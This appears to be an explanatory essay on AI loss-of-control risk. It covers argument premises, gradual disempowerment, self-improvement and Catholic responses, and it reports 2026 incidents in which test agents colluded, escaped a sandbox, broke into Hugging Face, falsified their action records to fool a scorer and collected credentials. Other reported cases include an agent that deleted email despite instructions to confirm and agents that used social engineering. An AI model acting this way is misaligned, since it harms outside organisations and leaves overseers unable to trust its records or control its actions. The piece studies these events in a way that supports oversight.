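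The premise that people couldn't undo the result has the least direct evidence. Nobody has seen a permanent loss of control over AI, and evidence from one large enough to settle the question would come too late to act on. Both sides therefore have to argue from comparisons with industries, ants and power stations, which is a good reason for both to be less confident.

### How doubts about five premises add up

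Suppose Priya and Tom both treat the five premises as independent. Priya thinks each is 80% likely, so she puts the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Tom thinks each is 50% likely, which gives about 3%. A seemingly ordinary disagreement of 30 percentage points on each premise makes Priya's estimate of the risk more than ten times Tom's, so she is likely to think he is complacent and he is likely to think she is hysterical.

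The premises aren't independent, however. A more capable agent is better at getting past its overseers, better at evading monitoring and harder to remove afterwards, so if one premise is true, the others become more likely. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is generally hard to control, which would make each premise 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is generally easy, which would make each 10% likely. He still gives each premise 50% overall. But the chance that all five are true is now about 30%, because they tend to be true together if AI is hard to control.

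The connection between the premises can also lower the total probability. If an agent with an unintended goal causes a frightening accident early on, companies may tighten their oversight, making a later agent less likely to get through. The safest method is to ask how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. If the answer is 80% for each of five premises, multiplying them gives about 33% without assuming that the premises are independent.

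Neither 33% nor 3% is the whole risk, because the five premises describe only one way to lose control. If Tom gives 3% to sudden loss, 5% to a slow loss of influence and 4% to a disastrous accident among many agents, the chance of at least one is a little under 12%. All these figures are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and the sums here can't measure the actual risk, but they are useful for finding which premise Priya and Tom should be arguing about.

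### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a hostile agent or a moment of takeover. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, incentives could gradually pull the economy, culture and the state away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

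People have influence over institutions partly because institutions need them. A firm needs workers, so workers can strike or leave. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has some reason to keep them content even when it would rather not. AI could gradually take over most of this work. Each firm that replaced its staff would save money, and a firm that refused would lose customers to one that didn't. The government would come to depend on taxes from a few highly automated companies and listen to them more carefully than to citizens, who could still vote but would have less to bargain with. Newspapers, films and advice would increasingly come from AI systems that companies tune for attention, so people's idea of what they want would shift as well. Each change would make the next one easier, and none would require anyone to break a rule.

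This helps explain what it could mean for humanity to lose control of its future. A parliament might lose the ability to raise taxes on the country's largest companies, or to shut down a harmful industry, because too much of the country depended on them. Chin and colleagues also summarise work by Bales, who distinguishes between AI systems that dominate people, those that undermine people's power to get what they want, and those that take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could involve the last two without domination.

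Critics' best argument is that the process is slow. If adoption takes decades, voters and courts have time to object, and they have often forced powerful industries to change. Adoption can also be much slower than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Machines have also replaced much human labour in the past without making governments indifferent to citizens.

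But time helps only if people can agree on when to act. Each step in this story may benefit those who take it, since services get cheaper and the replaced managers may get generous severance. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence where it becomes excessive, and strengthening human influence. Measurement seems the natural place to start, because without it nobody can tell whether a country is delegating sensibly or giving up its ability to change course.

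### Accidents that no agent intends

Suppose one of Daniel's suppliers uses an agent to chase late payments. The agent sends a reminder with a new invoice number whenever it finds no record of payment after an hour. Daniel's agent pays any invoice with a new number. The supplier's bank takes a day to record payments, so the supplier's agent keeps sending reminders and Daniel's agent keeps paying them all night. Both agents have followed their instructions. The supplier's log shows reminders that got prompt replies, and Daniel's log shows invoices paid on time, so neither company would see anything wrong until morning.

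Something similar has already happened with much simpler programs. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and, according to *TASRA*, erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes. No one in particular was responsible. People then stepped in and reversed the damage.

*TASRA* also tells a fictional story of a much slower accident, the "production web". Competing firms buy software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Firms that keep people in charge can't match the prices of fully automated rivals, and most of them fail. Automated companies in mining, freight, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another because it is faster. At first, life gets better and goods are cheap. But auditors can no longer understand how the companies work, and the companies eventually deplete farmland, drinking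 water and even oxygen while people try to agree on how to stop them.

The story combines multi-agent accidents with gradual disempowerment, and it depends on several strong assumptions. People have to keep accepting the automated companies' terms long after the harm begins, and the companies have to keep operating without human customers. Smaller versions are easier to believe. In another *TASRA* story, employers use an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. People it flags can't find work, some of them steal, and their arrests confirm the prediction.

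After the flash crash, markets adopted better automatic pauses in trading, which suggests that people can learn to contain such accidents. But a stock exchange has an operator who can halt all trading, and nobody has that power over thousands of companies whose agents email one another. *TASRA* calls for institutions that can monitor these interactions worldwide. Such institutions would probably catch some accidents, but they would also see almost everything companies do, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

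### The part ordinary organisations play

All these routes become easier when organisations are careless in familiar ways. Barrett and colleagues study this with STPA, an engineering method developed for safety-critical industries. Analysts using it treat an accident as a failure of control and look for ways each instruction could go wrong before anything has happened. Daniel's instruction to stop, for example, might never come, come when it shouldn't, come too late, or last for the wrong length of time. Analysts can also use the method to find dangers that arise when every part works as designed, as with the two agents that paid and billed each other all night.

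Many of the failures they list have little to do with clever AI. Imagine the year before Daniel's Tuesday. The company buys the agent when no regulation covers it, so the finance director writes a rule: no payment over €1,000 without approval. After six months without trouble, which may have been luck, she decides the rule is unnecessary and raises the limit to €50,000. The software vendor adds abilities in an update, and nobody revisits the rule. The company also lets two clerks go, so by the time Daniel notices odd payments, switching the agent off would mean that no supplier gets paid that week. The director, who pushed for the purchase, would rather wait and see.

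None of these decisions is outrageous on its own. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that controls frequently decay as organisations grow complacent, until some event exposes several weaknesses together. The usual mistake afterwards is to fix only the immediate fault. Daniel's company might block duplicate invoices and assume it is safe, even though it had dropped its limits on the agent and could no longer turn it off without harming the business. Regular audits, and a new review whenever the software changes, would have caught both problems.

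Barrett and colleagues worked through only one example, an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats. Their study covers a single system in daily use and leaves out interactions between agents in different systems, as well as AI that improves itself. They also acknowledge that the method may not work for superintelligence. Still, their analysis weakens the comforting idea that oversight fails only against a brilliant opponent.

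### How self-improving AI would shorten the time for correction

The remedies so far, such as audits, new laws and better tests, all take time, and recursive self-improvement would reduce the time available. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines could lead to a loss of control. Suppose the first such AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A thorough safety test that takes four months would fit into the first two gaps, of 12 and 6 months, but not the third, of 3 months. From then on, each model would be replaced before people finished testing it, and an unintended goal could pass from one generation to the next before anybody found it.

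Some evidence suggests that AI is taking over parts of this work. OpenAI's estimates of how much research its agents finish without help rose quickly during 2026. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang is well placed to know what is coming, but his warning is a forecast by an executive whose company is competing to develop AI.

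Other results, such as METR's failure to get useful evaluations out of AI models, suggest that people are still essential. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in August 2026, rests on two case studies, which its subtitle calls "early evidence". Agents appear to be much better at carrying out well-defined research than at judging which research is worth doing, and a process without people would need both abilities.

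Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence even if it worked. They argue that an AI system's ability to rewrite its own code doesn't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Developers with a better design would still have to wait for chips, electricity, experiments and permission. This is a strong objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion over a weekend. It is weaker reassurance that people could correct a faulty system in time, because they can lose the time they need for testing well before AI research becomes fully automatic. If AI halves the work of building a model while safety tests take as long as before, developers already face more pressure to cut the tests short. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive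 self-improvement is achieved.

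## What have AI agents done outside their instructions so far?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and hadn't told them to attack real systems. The break-in lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI began to uncover it on 19 July, eight days after it started.

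The incident is unusually well documented. OpenAI published its own account, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a second. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

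### The Hugging Face break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program to break into through one particular flaw. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

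Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were running at the same time. It left a request for help on an internal service they all used to install software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but within three hours 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

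The agents also divided up the work. One with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Some agents agreed to wreck their own attempts at the test so that the rest could learn from the results. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack escalated, more than 90% joined in.

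OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and people had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages during training and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later security response didn't grasp its significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI allegedly took for part of a test |
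| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and approved new tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and found the login details | OpenAI kept the tests running |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
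| 19–21 July | Lost their access as OpenAI began stopping the tests | OpenAI got an alert on the 19th, made the connection on the 20th and went public on the 21st |

The claim about the June alert comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has tested the claim. But OpenAI acknowledges the late May sighting, which came almost eight weeks before the alert that finally led to an investigation.

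OpenAI didn't knowingly stop the attack either. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them unexpectedly. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It's hard to say how far the agents would have got otherwise.

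By then they had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied private test material into a public dataset. According to the lawsuit, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on the repairs. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. It quarantined the research model and delayed some of its training while it tightened security.

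### What were the agents after?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some of them had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked.

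The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make the second check, so any agent could have passed by handing in the flag it had calculated. They broke into another company, in OpenAI's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score."

The same mistaken belief led agents to falsify records. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% made the record show one command while a different one ran, though every case the investigators found was a small trial. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents always wanted to fool the scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about the motive, but people need the same records to find out what an agent did, so a false record misleads them too.

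Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but considered continuing to reach the goal. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some destroyed things to prevent private data from being transferred. So the models had learned something about limits, but not enough to stop most of them once hundreds of others were going ahead.

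This account of the motive calls for caution. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would cover and could remove confidential material from their report. The seven questions the two sides agreed on did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, did most of the reading. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The main events are much more certain, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each had their own records of them.

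### Other cases

In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company disclosed six more incidents under those rules later that month and another four in October. The October cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

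On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the text a model works from, was reset, and it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If so, a safety measure caused the problem, though OpenAI said it was uncertain.

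Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from security tests in which it had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 had a fictional company to attack, found a real one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
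- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task, then backed off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

In the Opus 4.7 case, the agent barely departed from its instructions. It did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong company, and most of the blame seems to belong to whoever set up the test. The research model's case is more encouraging because the model backed off, though only after the damage to those accounts.

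In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were prone to social engineering, or deceiving or manipulating people to get something from them. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times. Comparing the two counts is fair only if both models had about the same number of chances to act this way.

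Chinese developers have reported similar behaviour. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open a hidden connection to an outside server.

These incidents all come from tests, training or research. A less dramatic one, closer to what most users might meet, happened at home to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. She let an agent called OpenClaw look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox, and she had grown overconfident.

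Yue lost control of her agent for as long as it took her to cross the house. She is an expert in alignment and had given the agent a clear instruction, and nobody had removed any safeguards as a test. However, she could have withheld its permission to delete.

### How many incidents have there been?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the highest rate it has recorded. Other counts are far smaller. METR had documented 44 cases in which an agent did something its user didn't want, escaped from a test or made up its results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI alone of at least 80 cases, of which the company had disclosed only 27.

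At 11.3 a day, the think tank's total passes METR's 44 in four days, most likely because the two count different things. A tracker that collects reports can include any user's story about an agent that deleted a folder, while METR's list covers agents from major developers. Even a single event can be counted in several ways. The July break-in was one incident, but it involved about 700 attackers and, by California's estimate, 17,600 separate actions.

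Incident trackers usually start with published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports, summarises them by computer program, and sorts them into incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Its entry on the July events, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company, and also states that "no agents left OpenAI's network". This may mean that the model's files stayed on OpenAI's machines, but someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that nothing had got out.

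The severity of these incidents is hard to grade. OpenAI rated its own incident "critical", and outsiders can't easily compare that rating with another company's. Stix and colleagues' scale can be used for any company's incidents, but it depends mainly on cost, so even the Hugging Face break-in probably rates only as a deviation unless it cost more than about a billion dollars.

Reports of incidents can increase even if incidents don't. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one serious problem with an agent in a year, and one in 50 discloses it publicly. An incident tracker would count 20. If a famous break-in the next year makes companies more alert and one in 20 discloses, the tracker would count 50, although the number of problems is the same. The count also has to be compared with the number of agents in use. If that number doubled while the number of problems stayed the same, agents would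 have become safer on average.

The think tank recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days from 9 July, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March, or about 24 more over the month. Closer attention may well have affected this count, because the period included the announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI, when journalists and users were probably looking for similar stories. OpenAI's new rules then led to ten disclosures in two months, some of them about events from months before.

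The counts can also be much too low. The wiki episode came to light because outsiders happened to find it, and Yue's because she posted about it. A company that discovers an agent reading the wrong files has good commercial reasons to say nothing. The counts are fairly good evidence that these events are common enough to study, but researchers can't use them to tell whether agents are getting safer or more dangerous. For that, they would need to know how much work agents do, and they would need mandatory reporting rules that stay the same from year to year.

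### Warning shot, security failure or reward-seeking?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". Cotra wrote in a personal essay at Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one. On this reading, the damage matters less than the abilities the agents showed. They found flaws nobody knew about, cooperated across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and continued for days without direction. A more capable model with worse aims could do the same things and be harder to stop.

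A company has some reason to describe a break-in like this as a warning about powerful technology, since that is less embarrassing than being accused of carelessness. In an August letter, Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state officials nevertheless wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its environment was in fact secure and isolated. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think that known methods would have prevented the break-in.

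OpenAI hadn't used its monitors on this test. It later ran its current monitoring system on the records and found that the system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. So an agent that someone uses through ChatGPT at work is unlikely to behave like the ones in July.

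Still, "security failure" describes only part of what happened. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it failed because the agents inside worked together to find new ways out. Even if engineers repaired every known flaw, they would still need to find out why hundreds of agents were looking for one.

Reward-seeking best explains the agents' behaviour. During the training that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that complicated cheating, such as searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools, became more common. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in the records suggests that the agents wanted revenge, freedom or control of anything beyond the test.

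Some evidence goes against the more alarming predictions about self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own chances. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some noted the error and waited, and one politely told the message board that the login no longer worked. But they also collected logins, tools and administrator rights that had no direct use for their tasks, because these might be useful later. This is close to what Bostrom predicted about resources, but without the fear of being switched off.

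These readings are more compatible than their supporters often suggest. Training probably led the agents to try, and poor security let them succeed. Whether future incidents are worse depends on how quickly models improve compared with people's ability to monitor them. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from strangers. The email scripts in November suggest such fixes can have side effects.

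The incidents strongly support the five-premise argument's premise about unintended goals. They also support its premise about oversight, although money and attention could have largely prevented the oversight failures. They are much weaker evidence on whether agents could outmanoeuvre people who were actually watching. They provide no evidence for an irreversible loss of control, since people regained control every time. Hugging Face regained it in two and a half days while knowing very little about its attacker.

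That record of recovery is less comforting because Hugging Face, the wiki's owner and the business that Opus 4.7 mistook for a fictional one hadn't agreed to take any risk, and some of them had to clean up afterwards. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That may be a fair defence for OpenAI, but it offers little reassurance to people who run websites.

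### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

Over about a week in mid-November, a series of American computer systems failed. Microsoft's email went down, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott lost services, as did users of the National Security Agency's classified internal network. After the summer's incidents, many people suspected that AI was responsible.

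Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, soon backed the suspicion, saying on Fox News that a technology expert had told him "super intelligence" could be responsible (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). He didn't name the expert or offer evidence. By the next day, a Fortune headline presented this unnamed person's guess as an admission by the government: *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

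"AI did it" could mean three things here. An agent might have broken into the systems or changed them without permission, as happened in July. Engineers might have used AI to write faulty code. Or AI might have found so many security flaws that people rushed out repairs and broke something. Only the third explanation has some support, and it involves no loss of control over any AI system. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed, which put companies and agencies under pressure to fix them all at once. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that sources from Wall Street and the NSA had told Congress much the same. The article is about hurried updates, although its headline could be read as an admission that AI had acted on its own.

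Officials have established more about the FAA's nationwide ground stop than about the other incidents. The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a contractor's technician had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through. This flooded the network with signals, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, and led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the agency's new AI tool had played no role.

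For the other failures, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own explanations. Chase blamed a software bug, Microsoft a hidden defect exposed by heavy traffic, and Apple an internal update it didn't describe. The National Security Agency blamed routine maintenance. These explanations are plausible but lack detail, and officials had made them harder to trust by ruling out a cyberattack before they knew the cause. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how officials could know it wasn't an attack if they didn't know the cause. The FAA's account had also changed several times in four days.

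T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company called Guardrail, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "statistically improbable" for so many failures to happen by chance. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough check. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

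Five outages a month is about 1.2 a week. If outages occur independently, the chance of three or more in any given week is about 11%, which means roughly six such weeks a year. So even if all three had fallen in the same week, that would not have been suspicious. The calculation is crude, because outages aren't fully independent and the count probably came too early to include Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. It does suggest that most of the apparent pattern came from which systems failed, because people notice when they can't fly or reach their bank.

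AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines* discusses the November outages alongside the July attack and asks what will happen when no government is behind the next attack. That is a reasonable question about the future, but the July attack isn't evidence about the November outages. Investigators could attribute the July attack to AI because they had records of it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI had the agents' own messages about what they were doing. Nobody has published similar records for the outages.

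Even the router explanation is provisional. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and on 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of its work. At a Senate hearing that day, he complained that the company hadn't handed over its network logs. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports L3Harris's reply that FAA officials had been able to read the logs at its headquarters since 14 November.

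## What have religious leaders and writers asked for?

In May 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI needed to be "disarmed". An encyclical is a long public letter setting out Catholic teaching.

Leo signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier pope, Leo XIII, responded to the industrial revolution. Leo XIII was worried about how factory owners treated their workers, not about people losing control of the machines. The date suits the new encyclical, whose main concern is what powerful people and companies will do to everyone else with AI.

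Two Vatican departments had already addressed some of these issues in *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the document examined AI in schools, hospitals, workplaces and war, warned against lethal autonomous weapons, and asked for regulatory decisions at several levels of society. The encyclical carries much more authority for Catholics than that document.

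### What the encyclical asks for

In paragraph 98 Leo observes that developers only partly understand the systems they build. An engineer can calculate what load will make a bridge collapse, but an AI developer mostly has to run the model and see what it does. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly and to doubt that the tests have found every problem.

Paragraph 105 requires that someone answer for each decision. In paragraph 106 Leo asks for prudence, rigorous evaluation and, at times, a slower pace. He quoted that paragraph in August, in a speech to Catholic politicians that the Vatican published as *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The quoted passage calls for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility".

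A slower pace "at times" is much milder than a ban. Suppose a company plans to release a model in March, but its testers ask for four more months because they keep finding behaviour they can't explain. By Leo's reasoning, the company should wait. The decision is harder if the testers disagree or a competitor releases a similar model in April.

In paragraph 107, Leo argues that alignment isn't enough if a few people decide which values a system should have. Suppose every large employer buys the same hiring agent, and it perfectly follows its instructions, including one to reject anyone with a two-year gap in their CV. Nobody has lost control of the agent, but a woman who spent two years looking after her dying father can't get an interview at any of them. Leo wants people to discuss the ethical frameworks behind such systems openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice".

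In paragraph 110 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV calls for disarming AI. He explained the call in a speech at the launch on 25 May, reproduced in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention, and that disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death." He compared AI with nuclear energy, which he thinks should serve everyone, and told his audience not to fear AI.

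The comparison helps show what he opposes but is less useful as a plan. Inspectors can count warheads and tell a missile from a power station. But the same AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it, so a government can't disarm AI by collecting the dangerous copies. It would have to regulate who uses the models, for what purposes and with which permissions.

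### Does Leo fear software that escapes control?

At the launch he briefly addressed loss of control in its plain sense, describing "very troubling" reports of weapons systems that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". But he immediately turned to algorithms that deny people healthcare, jobs or security because of biased data, and these can do exactly what their owners want.

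Leo's August speech is more telling because he gave it a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. He asked for laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, ensure transparency and strengthen democratic institutions. He warned of a "subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine who is seen and digital platforms shape public debate without accountability. He also worried that poorer countries would come to depend on richer ones for technology. He didn't mention the break-in or propose anything specifically for stopping an agent that ignores its instructions.

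Pope Leo is closer to the idea of gradual disempowerment. In a speech in Paris in September, he complained that people attribute intelligence to computers while judging human lives by efficiency, and that those who no longer seem productive are "rejected and discarded" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect governments and firms to have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need. Leo replies that a person's worth never depended on that work. Both can be right, but a worker who has lost her bargaining power still needs some way to make an employer or a government act on her dignity, which is partly why Leo emphasizes law so much.

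Protecting people from domination can make it harder to keep software under control. If governments allowed only three closely supervised companies to build frontier models, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but three boards would choose the values that Leo wants everyone to debate. Letting anybody download the models would reduce the boards' power, but then nobody could recall a dangerous copy.

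Leo leans towards sharing. Catholic teaching holds that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family and that private property comes second to this. In paragraph 67 he adds patents, algorithms, platforms and data to these goods, and objects when a few people hold them "without adequate forms of sharing and access". He could mean sharing the benefits instead of the software itself. Nuclear power, which he uses as a comparison, works roughly that way, since many people want cheap electricity from reactors but very few want instructions for enriching uranium put online.

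### Someone has to answer for what an agent does

The demand that somebody answer for each decision is probably the easiest religious demand to turn into law. When the payment agent at Daniel's company sent out €200,000 by mistake, the agent couldn't repay the money or lose its job. The vendor who sold it or the finance director who raised its spending limit could have answered for the error. Both might have checked more carefully if they had known they would be held responsible.

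A person can be responsible for a decision without having approved it, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions in a few days, and no employee could have read all of them beforehand. Somebody could still have been responsible for starting the test, reducing the safeguards and letting the test continue.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan and moral philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that developers, companies and governments must take responsibility for AI systems. Technologists, he says, shouldn't be able to use the "black box" complexity of what they have built as an excuse. He would never let an AI system decide to deprive someone of liberty or make a lethal decision, whether in war, in a court or in a hospital.

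If an intensive care unit has one bed and two patients, a program may well predict better than a tired doctor which of them is more likely to survive. Benanti's rule presumably allows the doctor to look at the prediction but requires her to decide. That requirement is useful only if she sometimes disagrees with the program. If she approves every recommendation, the program effectively determines who gets the bed, though she is still responsible for the choice.

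Benanti writes that human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning, which belong to the soul and its "divine spark", and that no algorithm can have them. He concludes that AI systems must remain legal objects and can never have rights, because rights belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection.

Someone who doesn't believe in souls can accept the argument about responsibility without the rest. Courts need a defendant who can pay compensation and will behave differently next time, and a company fits that description much better than its software does. The argument about rights depends more on faith. A newborn baby has rights long before she is capable of duties, so Benanti's test can't explain her rights on its own, and a Catholic would explain them by her soul.

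A reader who commented on Benanti's essay raised two good objections. The first was that nobody knows what souls do, so even if people have them and machines don't, the difference can't tell anyone how capable a machine could become. This matters for safety because a person who is sure that software can't really think may also assume that it can't outwit her, even though a chess program without a soul will beat her at chess. The second was that it is unwise to mistreat something merely because one believes it has no soul. But a court could hold a company responsible for its agent without deciding whether the agent has a soul, just as it holds a dog's owner responsible for the dog.

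### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Benanti asks for more than the encyclical's "slower pace". He calls it morally unacceptable to build systems that people can't control, or to hand too many important decisions to them. He would allow superintelligence development only with sufficient oversight, a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and clear public consent. He also wants binding international treaties with independent enforcement. Secular campaigners have asked for much the same.

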